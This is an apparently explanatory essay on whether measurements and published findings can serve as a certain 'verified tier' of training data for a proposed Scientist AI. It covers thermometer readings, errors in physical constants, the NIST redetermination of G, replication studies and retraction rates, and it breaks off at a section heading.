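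| The patient had a fever | The probe had reached the body's temperature, and 37.9 °C counts as a fever | A probe that slipped, a recent hot drink, a higher threshold | Something about one person's health |
| The drug lowers fever | Many such readings exist, the treated patients were comparable with untreated ones, and the result carries over to other people | Fevers that were falling anyway, chance, patients missing from the results | What to expect when other people take the drug |

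The step from the display to the probe can fail badly. In the 1730s, as the NYU notes describe, the explorer Johann Georg Gmelin read −120 °F from a mercury thermometer in Siberia. He read the scale accurately, but the temperature it indicated was wrong because the mercury had frozen, which it does at about −38 °F, and had shrunk far down the tube.

Whether a temperature counts as a fever depends partly on a definition. Clinicians often draw the line at 38.0 °C, but some use 37.8 °C for frail older people. A frail older patient at 37.9 °C therefore has a fever by the second rule but not by the first. A dataset that stores only "the patient had a fever" doesn't show which rule the hospital used.

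Small doubts also add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the digits are right 99.9% of the time, the sensor is sound 99% of the time, and the nurse places the probe properly 95% of the time. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%, but recording the patient's temperature as a fact treats it as 100%.

The statement about the display is the safest of the four and the least informative, but it can still be false. Someone might type 39.7 instead of 37.9, or invent the patient, even if there is no fault in the physics. Honest observers can also report things that never happened. In the 1920s, assistants in Hans Pettersson's laboratory watched a screen for faint flashes from atomic particles. When the visiting physicist James Chadwick secretly set the equipment so that no particles could reach the screen, they reported flashes at nearly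 the same rate.

### Recording readings instead of facts

A developer could still store only the safest kind of statement. "The patient's temperature was 37.9 °C" would become "this thermometer's display showed 37.9", and the patient's temperature would be a latent variable for the model to infer.

Storing measurements as instrument readings helps when an instrument is faulty. Suppose fifty temperature readings from one hospital ward are all half a degree higher than those from the other wards. A model that has stored them as thermometer readings can infer that the ward probably has a bad thermometer. If it has stored them as the patients' actual temperatures, it has to infer that those patients are warmer, and may attribute the difference to an infection.

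The drawback is that the model now needs to know how thermometers work. It would learn much of this from manuals, textbooks and papers, which Scientist AI treats as communication acts. The measurements were supposed to help the model decide which testimony to believe, but the model needs testimony to understand the measurements. This can still work, because evidence can support both at once, but the measurements are no longer independent of testimony. Many archives have also discarded the readings and kept only the processed result.

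There is also no natural point at which to stop making records more cautious. A developer worried about typing errors could change the record to "the nurse wrote that the display showed 37.9". That is a communication act, so if every measurement were recorded this way, the verified tier would be empty.

In the twentieth century, the logical empiricists wanted to test theories against observation sentences that everyone could accept. One proposal was to report only how things look to the observer, who can hardly be wrong about that. But reports of private experience are vague, and nobody else can check them. Carl Hempel preferred facts that any bystander could confirm, such as a pointer lining up with a mark on a dial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the search for a pure observation language failed and most philosophers have given it up.

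*The Terminal Obsession* (2025), a book chapter on empiricism, traces the problem to the wish for a strict division between experience and everything else in science. It describes a kind of empiricism that gives the two different statuses, but whose proponents have never managed to say where the boundary is. Scientist AI does not rest on that philosophy, but its unwritten sorting rules face the same difficulty.

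### Data and phenomena

James Bogen and James Woodward argued in 1988 that scientists seldom test theories against individual readings. They distinguished data, the particular records that an experiment produces, from phenomena, the stable events and regularities that scientists infer from those records, such as lead melting at about 327.5 °C.

No theory of metals predicts what a given thermometer will show at a given time, because too many other things affect the reading. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical signals in nerves, his readings depended on the nerve, the position of the electrodes, the state of the equipment, and the heavy footsteps of his teacher, A. V. Hill, on the stairs outside. Katz could recognise the disturbance from Hill's footsteps, but other disturbances are harder to recognise, and separating them from the signal takes knowledge of causes and statistics.

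This is a strong reply to the worry that one bad reading could mislead science, since a phenomenon can show up in many sets of data with different flaws. It is less reassuring for a verified tier, because even a useful fact like the melting point of lead is a conclusion from data. To reach it, somebody chose which readings to average and which to leave out.

Leaving readings out can mislead even when every remaining record is true. In April 1912 Robert Millikan, who was measuring the charge of the electron with drops of oil, wrote "Publish" beside the data for one drop. He then calculated the charge, found that it did not fit his other results, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the data for that drop or his reason for leaving it out. Checking his published readings one at a time would not have revealed the omission.

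### How much harm does theory do?

Theory often improves measurements, and a report that assumes a true theory can itself be true, so theory-ladenness need not be a serious problem. For example, a metal ruler grows slightly in warm weather, and engineers correct for this with an equation for how metals expand. Without this correction, the measured length would be less accurate. Votsis notes that some philosophers who accept theory-ladenness think it can make observation reports more truthful.

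The theory behind an instrument is also often separate from the theory under test. A mercury thermometer works by expansion, but the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin and his colleagues argued that you can still use one to test whether objects expand when heated. To avoid circularity, they said, you can first calibrate it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which does not rely on expansion. Even when the two theories overlap, they may not settle the result in advance. Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in equal units, but his experiment could have shown that it does not.

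Physicists can't always check a measurement with an independent instrument. For example, they estimate the masses of two colliding black holes from a gravitational wave using models based on general relativity, in extreme conditions where the theory has had little other testing. To look for errors, they subtract the modelled signal from the data and check that only noise remains. They also check that the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal give consistent answers. These checks can expose some false assumptions, but an error that fits both parts equally well might go undetected.

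These replies show that depending on theory does not make a measurement false, but they do not make measurements certain. If one of the assumptions is false, the measurement can be false too, and people then need to be able to revise the result.

Kuhn gave an example in which chemists relied on a theory to improve their measurements. Dalton proposed that the weights of the elements in a compound are in whole-number proportions, but some of the best measurements of the time contradicted him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on measurement, later chemists assumed that Dalton was right and used his law to refine their methods. A model that had accepted the earlier measurements as exact would have had to reject the law permanently.

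### Trained models and constructed labels

Scientists are taking more and more steps to get from an instrument's reading to a result. A functional MRI scanner picks up radio signals. Software estimates blood oxygen from the signals, and then brain activity from the oxygen. Climate scientists estimate past air temperatures in places that had no thermometer by fitting a computer model of the atmosphere to readings from nearby. They then use those estimates as data for judging other climate models.

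Somebody at least wrote down the assumptions in such software, whereas an instrument that contains a trained model has learned from examples how its readings relate to the quantity it measures. For example, a wristband might use a neural network to estimate core body temperature from skin temperature and pulse. If its training examples all came from hospital patients, it might be wrong about athletes, whose resting pulse is low, and nobody could find the mistake by checking an equation. Its training would also have needed reference temperatures from another thermometer, so it may have inherited that thermometer's errors.

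This matters for Scientist AI because Bengio and colleagues count the outputs of executed programs as factual observations. It is a fact that the wristband's program returned 37.9, but that doesn't establish that the wearer's temperature was 37.9 °C. A careless conversion could easily replace the first claim with the second.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for a leading machine learning conference, that every ground truth is a human construction, including direct measurements. Munn and colleagues made a similar argument. Somebody chooses the instrument, its resolution, its location, how often it records and which labels to allow, sometimes only because of money or what equipment was available.

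One research team trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. When the team merged the types into 5 broader ones, a newly trained model reached 92%, though the terrain itself had not changed. Which set of labels is better depends on whether the people choosing a landing site need the finer distinctions.

The other team catalogued fresh impact craters, and counted a crater as fresh only if there were images of the spot from before and after it appeared. A crater that formed last year in a place with no earlier image would probably be labelled "not fresh", which is correct under the team's definition but false in ordinary English. Because a language model learns mostly from ordinary English, the statement "this crater is not fresh" could enter its verified tier as a falsehood, even without any human or camera error.

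Högberg and colleagues recommend documenting such choices, building several ground truths for the same task and comparing the results. They want people to speak of "situated reliability", meaning reliability in a stated context. The crater case shows why this sensible advice is needed. Their title contrasts a human construction with an objective truth, which is a stronger claim than the examples support. The craters exist whatever people put in the catalogue or mean by "fresh", and once the definition is fixed, a camera can show that an entry is wrong. A verified tier should therefore keep the definition with the label. "The survey has no image of this site from before the crater appeared" is much more likely to be true than "this crater is not fresh", even though it is clumsier.

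## How often have measured physical constants been wrong?

Physical constants are the best candidates for measurements that an AI could treat as certain. These are quantities, such as the speed of light in empty space, that have the same value everywhere as far as anyone knows. Laboratories measure the same constants repeatedly over many decades, so we can check earlier values against later, better ones. Most of the old values are close to the truth, but their errors exceed the stated uncertainties much more often than they should.

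### Error bars that were too short

Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, found that physicists' stated uncertainties for several constants were consistently too small. They compared old measurements with later, far more precise values and counted how often the later value fell outside the range that should have contained the true value with 98% probability. If the stated uncertainties had been accurate, about two in a hundred ranges would have missed.

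One of their series covers the speed of light from 1875 to 1958. Today's value is 299,792.458 kilometres per second. In 1907 Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey calculated 299,788 from electrical measurements, which was less than 5 km/s too low. The measurements made between 1935 and 1941 should have been more accurate, but they converged on a value about 17 km/s too low. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended 299,776 with a stated error of 4 km/s, but his value was off by about four times that much. By 1958 Keith Froome had measured 299,792.5 with microwaves.

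Because measured values of the speed of light had drifted over the years, some people suggested that light was slowing down, or that its speed rose and fell in cycles. This is reasonable if you take every measurement as exact, because a constant cannot have two values. Storing the old results in a model as certain facts would have forced a similar conclusion.

Henrion and Fischhoff also mention Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron. Fifteen years later it turned out to be wrong by 0.6%, or three times its standard uncertainty, because Millikan had used a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. Another case involves a number that describes a slight difference between how matter and antimatter behave. Six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differed from the average of those six by about seven standard uncertainties, and nothing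 in the experimental procedures explained why.

Part of the reason is that repeated readings reveal only random error. Youden (1961) noted in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that a laboratory often bases its error estimate on a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. That method misses a systematic error like the kitchen scale's extra 20 grams.

To allow for such errors, physicists have to judge how large an effect they might have overlooked, which their training doesn't tell them. Henrion and Fischhoff argue that this judgement is subjective, and that physicists make it with the same overconfidence that psychologists find in other people. For example, when people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the length of a river, the real length falls outside it much more often than 2% of the time.

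### What five sigma should mean

Scientists often express a disagreement in sigmas, where one sigma is one standard uncertainty. If errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 68% of results land within one sigma of the true value and about 95% within two. Only about one in 1.75 million should land more than five sigma away. Particle physicists require five sigma to announce a discovery because results with weaker support had often failed to hold up.

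Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, tested these expectations on about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and exercises in which several laboratories measure the same thing. Each quantity had at least five measurements with clearly stated uncertainties. Bailey kept results that their authors later retracted or amended, because they were the best available when published.

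Bailey compared the measurements of each quantity in pairs, which avoids having to decide which one is right. The formula is

z = |x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>| / √(u<sub>1</sub>² + u<sub>2</sub>²)

where the x's are the two measured values and the u's are their standard uncertainties. If one scale gives the mass of some flour as 500 ± 3 grams and another gives 525 ± 4 grams, the difference is 25 and the combined uncertainty is √(9 + 16) = 5. So z is 5, and the scales disagree by five sigma.

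Bailey also analysed a smaller set of 320 measurements of seven physical constants, including the speed of light, the Planck constant and the gravitational constant. The table gives the share of pairs of measurements that disagreed by more than a given number of sigmas.

| Measurements | More than 2 sigma | More than 5 sigma | More than 10 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
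| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically zero |

Five-sigma disagreements between measurements of physical constants were therefore over 100,000 times as common as a normal distribution predicts. The share of measurements that were badly wrong may be lower than 7.8%, because one bad measurement can create many disagreements. If one measurement in a set of ten is far off, it disagrees with the nine others, which make up 9 of the 45 possible pairs, or 20%. The gravitational constant also accounts for 89 of the 320 measurements, and large disagreements are less common without it. Still, even an error rate of a few percent would be high for data treated as unquestioned ground truth when training a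 model.

The numbers in the table have a heavy tail, which means that extreme results become rarer only slowly as they get more extreme. Ten-sigma disagreements were less than three times rarer than five-sigma ones, whereas in a normal distribution they would be tens of quadrillions of times rarer. Bailey found that Student's t-distribution fits the data well. Far from the centre of this distribution, the chance of a disagreement larger than z falls roughly as 1/z<sup>ν</sup>, where a smaller ν (the Greek letter nu) means a heavier tail. A normal distribution corresponds to an infinite ν. For the physical constants ν was about 1.8, so doubling z makes a disagreement that large only three or four times less likely.

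This makes it hard to correct the error bars by widening them slightly. If errors were normally distributed, a range of about two combined uncertainties would cover 95% of the differences between pairs of measurements. For the physical constants, the range had to be 7.2 combined uncertainties to cover the same share.

### Slipping rings and passing trains

You would expect a normal distribution when many small, independent errors add up, but nothing limits the size of a mistake. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the right answer was about 31. That error should probably have been noticed, but Bailey also collected errors that careful people missed for years. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), several measurements of radioactive half-lives disagreed with everyone else's because a ring that held the samples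 had been slowly slipping for 35 years. At a particle collider near Geneva, current leaking from the local railway disturbed the magnets, and nobody suspected the railway for five years.

Scientists look for such problems by checking whether the result changes when, for example, they use another instrument or take the data at night. These checks are more likely to catch large errors than small ones, but some large errors survive because truly independent checks are hard to make. Two instruments in the same laboratory may share a power supply, a calibration weight or a mistaken equation. Bailey shows mathematically that a small number of effective checks can produce the kind of tail seen in the data.

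Older, less reliable data don't explain the errors, since leaving out results from before 2000 barely changed most of the distributions. Fraud was probably too rare to matter much. Journals' preference for striking results is also an unlikely explanation, because if the errors were normally distributed, journals would have to reject millions of studies for every false five-sigma result they published.

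Great care does make large errors less common. When six leading national laboratories compared physical standards such as lengths and masses, the tails were much lighter, with ν about 10. Bailey estimates that about 0.1% of such results would still be five-sigma outliers, a thousand times the rate under a normal distribution. When the same laboratories measured things like mercury in salmon, the tails were heavy again.

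Agreement can also make measurements look more accurate than they are. Physics measurements from around the same time tend to agree more closely than measurements made years apart, which Bailey attributes to shared methods or to people's expectations. A physicist will probably search for a mistake if a result differs from the accepted value, but may stop looking once it matches. This may have happened with measurements of the speed of light in the 1930s. A developer who admits a value to the verified tier because several recent measurements agree could be counting the same mistake several times.

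### The same balance in two countries

The gravitational constant, which physicists call G or "big G", sets the strength of gravity. Isaac Newton's law says that two masses m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> at a distance r attract each other with a force

F = G × m<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>2</sub> / r²

The gravitational constant, G, is difficult to measure because the gravitational attraction between objects small enough to fit in a laboratory is tiny. *Measurements of the Newtonian constant of gravitation, G* (Rothleitner and Schlamminger, 2017) reviewed more than a dozen precise measurements from three decades and found that they differed from one another by much more than their uncertainties allowed.

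Most new experiments to measure G use a new design, so when a result differs, physicists struggle to explain why. Stephan Schlamminger, a physicist at NIST, decided to repeat an old experiment from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, which had obtained one of the highest values of G. In 2016 the BIPM shipped its apparatus to NIST's laboratory in Maryland.

According to NIST, the apparatus has eight metal cylinders. Four large ones stand on a carousel, and four smaller ones sit inside it on a disk that hangs from a metal strip about as thick as a human hair. Gravity pulls the small cylinders towards the large ones, which turns the disk and twists the strip. The team could measure how far the disk turned, or use voltages to hold it still and calculate the force from the voltage needed. An error that affected only one method might show up as a difference between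 their results.

According to Scientific American's *One scientist's 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity*, the team also replaced the hanging disk with one whose faces were perfectly parallel and rewrote the control software. They ran the experiment with copper masses and again with sapphire ones, in case the material affected the result.

Schlamminger worried about unconsciously steering the result towards the French value. So a colleague, Patrick Abbott, subtracted a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the masses and sealed the number in an envelope. Without it, nobody analysing the data could tell what value of G they were getting. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022, but held back after realising that air pressure might be affecting the results. He finally opened it at a conference on 11 July 2024. He was relieved at first, because the number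 was large and negative as he had hoped, but it turned out to be too large for the results to match the French value.

After almost two more years of analysis, the team published its value in the journal *Metrologia* in April 2026. Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* gives it with its uncertainty:

G = (6.67387 ± 0.00038) × 10<sup>−11</sup> m³ kg<sup>−1</sup> s<sup>−2</sup>

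NIST reports that its value of G is 0.0235% below the French result. *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (Kumar, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, gives the French value as (6.67554 ± 0.00016) × 10<sup>−11</sup> m<sup>3</sup> kg<sup>−1</sup> s<sup>−2</sup>, which makes the gap slightly larger, at 0.025%. If the two experiments are treated as independent, they disagree by about four sigma under Bailey's formula.

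NIST's website also has an abstract of *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) that gives a different result, 6.67366 ± 0.00020. The abstract lists one author fewer than the published paper, so it probably comes from an earlier version. With its smaller uncertainty, the disagreement with the French result would be about seven sigma. Software collecting verified facts from official websites could easily pick up the wrong number, which would not look suspicious in itself.

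NIST's announcement says that copper and sapphire gave "virtually identical results". That seems too generous, judging by the four values that Kumar quotes from the published paper:

| Masses | Disk free to turn | Disk held still |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 6.67402 ± 0.00020 | 6.67364 ± 0.00015 |
| Sapphire | 6.67364 ± 0.00063 | 6.67264 ± 0.00025 |

The highest and lowest of the four values differ by 0.00138, more than 80% of the gap between the NIST and French results. Kumar calculates that the four values scatter almost three times as much as their stated uncertainties and correlations suggest. The team's analysis allowed for an unexplained effect in each value, which probably helps explain why the final uncertainty is larger than three of the four individual uncertainties.

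### A twist from leftover air

The experiment also revealed a source of error that nobody had described before. It needs a vacuum, but even a good vacuum chamber contains a little gas. Schlamminger told The Debrief (*Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade*) that this gas and a tiny temperature difference together produce a false torque, or twisting force. In *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant using the BIPM Torsion Balance* (2024), Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues reported that a gas pressure effect had hampered their own earlier measurements.

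The French uncertainty did not include this torque, since nobody knew about it. It may have affected the French result, but Schlamminger doubts that it explains the whole difference. The sizes of the torques also suggest that it doesn't. Kumar gives about 1.4 piconewton metres for the false torque at NIST, compared with about 31,200 piconewton metres from gravity in the copper experiment. The gap between the two laboratories corresponds to nearly 8 piconewton metres, so the French apparatus would have needed a false torque more than five times as large as the one at NIST. Little information survives about the temperatures and pressure in the French laboratory, so it may be impossible to find out how much the torque affected the result there.

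Kumar found another small discrepancy. The torque was about 1.9 piconewton metres greater when the disk turned freely than when the voltages held it still. The difference was roughly the same for copper and sapphire, so it looks like a fixed disturbance rather than an error proportional to the force of gravity. Its cause is unknown.

The sealed envelope stopped the team from adjusting the result to match the French one. It could not prevent errors in the apparatus, and the later analysis took place after everyone knew roughly what the answer was. NIST considers an overlooked experimental error the most likely reason for the disagreement over G, although a gap in physicists' understanding of gravity remains possible.

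Bengio and colleagues suggest "replicated experimental measurements" as one kind of statement that could count as fact. Schlamminger and colleagues call their work the first replication of a high-precision measurement of the gravitational constant, G, and it did not reproduce the original value. A developer who applied the replication standard strictly would therefore admit neither value to the dataset. If a careless developer admitted both and stored them as exact, the dataset would contradict itself.

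### Correction, refinement and redefinition

An old value for a constant can stop being the current one for quite different reasons, and only some of them involve a mistake.

The worst case is a correction larger than the stated error. In 1941, the stated range for the speed of light was 299,772 to 299,780 km/s, and the true value was far outside it. Such a record would mislead a model even if it included the uncertainty. Such errors don't always come from the instrument. Bailey describes a 6.5-sigma change between 2006 and 2010 in the recommended value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. Physicists had inferred the constant partly from a measurement of the electron's magnetism, and the theoretical calculation connecting the two contained a mistake.

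More often, later work refines a value within its stated error. Froome's 1958 speed of light was 299,792.5 km/s with an uncertainty of 0.1, and today's value is inside that range. Refinement can be fast. Taylor and Cohen (1990), in *Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, reported that new results already gave uncertainties five to seven times smaller than those of the 1986 recommended values. Nobody had to withdraw the older ranges. But if a dataset had stored "the speed of light is 299,792.5 km/s" without the uncertainty, as an exact fact, later measurements would have shown it to be false.

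The remaining kind of change is a decision about units. Since 1983 the speed of light has been fixed at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second, because an international conference defined the metre as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so no experiment can now change the number. If you measure the speed of light with a ruler and a clock and get a different value, the error is in your ruler or your clock.

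The magnetic constant, by contrast, changed from a defined value to a measured one. It relates an electric current to the magnetic field that the current produces in empty space. The old definition of the ampere, the unit of current, fixed the constant at exactly 4π × 10<sup>−7</sup> newtons per ampere squared. In a 1997 discussion among physics teachers, Spagna listed it, correctly at the time, with the speed of light as a constant that people define rather than measure. But in 2019 a reform of the system of units fixed the charge of the electron instead, so physicists now have to measure the magnetic constant. BIPM (2025) gives 20 May 2019 as the date when the same reform took effect for the kilogram.

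The measured value still matches the old one to about nine digits, so few people would notice the difference. But "the magnetic constant is exactly 4π × 10<sup>−7</sup>" must have looked like one of the safest statements in physics. A model that learned it as a certainty in 2018 would have been wrong a year later, even though nobody had made an error. Including the date and the system of units would have prevented this.

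Scientists can't make all the constants certain by defining them, because each definition uses up some of the freedom to choose units. *New determination of the gravitational constant G* (Lu, 2020) considers the speed of light, the Planck constant, G, and the units of time, length and mass, and explains that only three of these six quantities can have defined values. The current system fixes the speed of light, the Planck constant and the second, so G still has to be measured. Because the speed of light is now defined, its number alone no longer contains any experimental finding about light, and that information is instead in the length of the metre.

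### How much the errors matter

Most of the errors are tiny in absolute terms, though the record looks alarming when measured in sigmas. The speed of light that physicists accepted in 1941 was wrong by less than 0.006%. That error would have changed the calculated time for light to reach the Moon, about 1.28 seconds, by less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Schlamminger, quoted by KVIA, compares the gap between the NIST and French values of G to being a millimetre or two off when measuring a person's height.

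The officially recommended value of G, which experts derive by combining the conflicting measurements, is 6.67430 ± 0.00015. Both it and the NIST value round to 6.67, and the two differ by only about one sigma. The French value rounds to 6.68 but is still within 0.1% of 6.67. Terry Quinn, who led the French measurement, told Scientific American that for most purposes the recommended value "is as good as we need at the moment." Someone who recorded G as "about 6.67" decades ago would not have had to change it, though the digits after that are still in dispute.

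Rounding does not protect against every error, however. In 1996 Germany's national measurement institute reported a G about 0.6% too high, which would round to 6.72. Bailey puts the disagreement with the accepted value at 50 sigma. The error took eight years to trace to a plausible but wrong assumption about part of the apparatus. Until then, the reason to keep "about 6.67" was that other measurements supported it.

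A cautious verified tier could therefore store constants to fewer digits than the best experiments report, keeping only the digits on which several different methods agree. However, the discarded digits are sometimes needed to compare theories. If gravity differs slightly from what Newton's law or general relativity predicts, a model could not detect the difference from a value of G given only as about 6.67.

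This solution also works less well outside physics. A physicist can round G to three digits and still have a very precise number, but medical results are usually much less precise to begin with. They also improve less steadily. Bailey found that a new measurement of a physical constant typically has a little over half the uncertainty of the best earlier one, while a new medical measurement is typically less certain than the best earlier one, because halving the uncertainty can require almost four times as many patients. A mistaken value for a constant will probably be followed by a better measurement before long, but a mistaken estimate of how well a drug works may not be.

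## How many published findings are retracted or fail to replicate?

Most findings in medicine and the social sciences are never checked by repeated measurement, as physical constants are. When researchers retested a large sample of social science findings, about half replicated. Journals retract, or formally withdraw, only a tiny fraction of what they publish. A developer who treated every published and unretracted finding as verified would probably accept many false ones.

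### A new test of 274 claims

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, testing each claim again with independent data. The papers appeared in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The sample comes from SCORE, a research programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded to find out how credible published research is. Every claim was a positive result, such as that two things are associated or that a treatment has an effect.

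The replication teams used the original materials when these were relevant and available, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance. The teams collected new data for 98 of the papers and used existing data that the original study had not used for the other 66. The success rates were similar, at 48% with new data and 51% with existing data.

By the most common standard, a replication succeeds if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. "Statistically significant" usually means that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time. By this standard, 151 of the 274 claims (55%) replicated. Some papers contributed several claims, and weighting every paper equally lowers the figure to 49%. For about 10% of papers, the new result was significant but contradicted the original pattern.

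The effects were also smaller in the replications. Tyner and colleagues expressed most of them as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, and the median fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other, so for the median effect, that share fell from about 6% to about 1%.

| Field | Papers tested | Replicated | Median original effect | Median new effect |
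|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Business | 36 | 47% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 43% | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Education looks best, but with only 13 papers this means little, and chance could easily explain all the differences in success rates between fields.

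Replication rates depend more on how success is defined than on the field. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 29% to 75%, with a median of 49%. The most generous criterion pools the original data with the new data, so the original result counts toward its own confirmation. The strictest requires the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error, so a paper can fail because the new effect is larger. Anyone admitting "replicated" findings to a verified tier would have to choose among these criteria.

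### Psychology, cancer and laboratory biology

SCORE followed two well-known projects. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported its attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies. Significant effects had appeared in 97% of the original studies but appeared in only 36% of the replications. A cancer biology project that finished in 2021 had planned to repeat 193 laboratory experiments from 53 papers. It completed only 50, from 23 papers, partly because the papers left out details the teams needed. The median effect in the replications was 85% smaller than in the original experiments.

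In biomedicine, a network of Brazilian laboratories reported in 2025 on its replications of experiments from Brazilian biology papers, covering three common laboratory methods. Of the 47 experiments with at least one valid replication, between 15% and 45% succeeded, depending on the criterion. So replication failures occur in laboratory experiments as well as in research based on questionnaires and surveys. Even with excellent instruments, a result may depend on a particular batch of cells or on luck.

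### Why a replication can fail

A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false, because the new study may have been too small to detect a real effect. Tyner and colleagues made their replications large, with a median 99.6% chance (statistical power) of detecting an effect as big as the original one.

The original effects were probably overestimated, so some replications may have failed by chance to detect effects that are real but much weaker than published. Journals prefer significant results, and a study is more likely to reach significance when chance has inflated its effect. In a subsample of 200 papers, 90% of the results were significant. With 545 participants, the median in the replications, a simple test would almost never miss a true correlation of 0.25, but it would miss a true correlation of 0.10 about one time in three.

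The setting may also have changed. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study of political behaviour that used President Obama to prompt a response. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what caused the original effect, and researchers often disagree about that.

A finding may also fail to replicate because it was false, through chance, a poor method or selective reporting. A single failure doesn't show which explanation is right. But when half of a large sample fails, with effects less than half as big as first reported, the result is much harder to attribute to unlucky replications.

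A successful replication can also mislead. If two studies use the same questionnaire to measure skill, but it actually measures confidence, both may find the same effect and researchers may misinterpret it in the same way. This is systematic error, as with the kitchen scale. Tyner and colleagues write that "Published and true are not synonyms" and see overconfidence as the main problem.

### The answers people gave

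When a finding fails to replicate, the data behind it may still be accurate. Suppose 200 people report how long they slept and rate their mood from 1 to 10. "Participant 12 rated her mood 4" is a record, like "the display showed 37.9", and it remains accurate even if a second survey finds no link between sleep and mood. The second survey would instead cast doubt on "people who sleep more are happier", which is a conclusion about people who never took part.

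Researchers make many decisions when they turn data into a finding, such as whom to exclude, whether to adjust for age, and which statistical test to use. SCORE measured how much those decisions matter by having at least five independent analysts reanalyze the original data from each of 100 papers. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found the opposite. Only 34% came within a narrow margin of the original effect size.

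Even repeating the original analysis on the original data often gave a different result. In 143 papers that SCORE checked this way, the numbers matched precisely in 54% and at least approximately in 74%. When the authors had shared both their data and their code, these rates were 77% and 91%.

A cautious developer could therefore store the answers as facts and leave the model to infer the conclusions. But SCORE could obtain data for only 24% of the 600 papers it assessed. For the rest, a dataset can hold only the published summary, which already contains the analysts' decisions. Many journals have since begun to require data sharing, so data should be available for a larger share of newer papers.

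### How often do journals retract papers?

Retraction is the main way journals tell readers not to rely on a paper. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn papers, has more than 68,000 retractions in its database. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (2025) puts the rate for 2000 to 2024 at 11.82 per 10,000 articles, or about one in 850. The rate was 14.65 in clinical and life sciences and 33.97 in electrical engineering and computer science, the latter about ten times the rate in physics.

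A low retraction rate may only mean that nobody has checked the papers. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions and found rates from 4 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi. Hindawi's rate rose sharply after another publisher, Wiley, bought it and investigated its journals. In testimony to the US Congress in April 2026, Retraction Watch called the growing rate "a sign of progress" but said that retractions still take too long and happen too rarely. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026), a post on the research blog archive Rogue Scholar, compares a current retraction rate of about 0.2% with estimates that 40% to over 80% of the remaining literature is unreliable. Those estimates are very rough, but even a far lower figure would greatly exceed the retraction rate.

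In Oppenlaender's data, 39% of retractions cite problems with the results or conclusions, 31% plagiarism, 26% concerns about the data and 23% concerns about peer review. The percentages overlap because a retraction can cite several reasons. A plagiarized measurement may still be correct, but it can look like independent confirmation, so it could help a false finding pass a test that counts agreeing papers.

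The delay between publication and retraction also varies by publisher. The median was 4.3 years at PLoS, about a year and a half at Elsevier, and 41 days at IEEE, which mostly retracted conference papers. Retraction Watch has reported that one journal removed two papers about caesium as a cancer treatment after 42 years, and that another retracted a paper about stents nine years after a journalist raised concerns. A dataset built today would contain many papers that journals will later retract.

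### Invented readings and real ones

When a paper is retracted because a researcher invented the data, even cautious records such as "the display showed 37.9" or "participant 12 rated her mood" are false, because those events never happened. Paper mills, businesses that write and sell fabricated manuscripts, produce such papers in bulk. A researcher quoted in The Scientist's *Rising retraction rates* describes the harm to other groups, who may try to repeat an experiment that never took place.

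If a finding is wrong because of a mistake in the analysis, the readings may still be good. For example, a researcher who averaged the wrong column can redo the calculation, and a model that had stored only the readings would not need correcting.

Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) mentions researchers who retracted and redid a study after discovering that a fungus had contaminated their experiments. Their instruments may have worked properly, in which case the recorded readings would still be true, but a record that the readings came from a clean sample would be false.

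The database can't provide a reliable count of retractions that involve invented readings. It uses 111 reason codes, often several for one paper, and a data concern can mean anything from fraud to a lost file. IEEE alone has 9,526 retractions whose notices give little or no information.

### From a retracted trial to a treatment guideline

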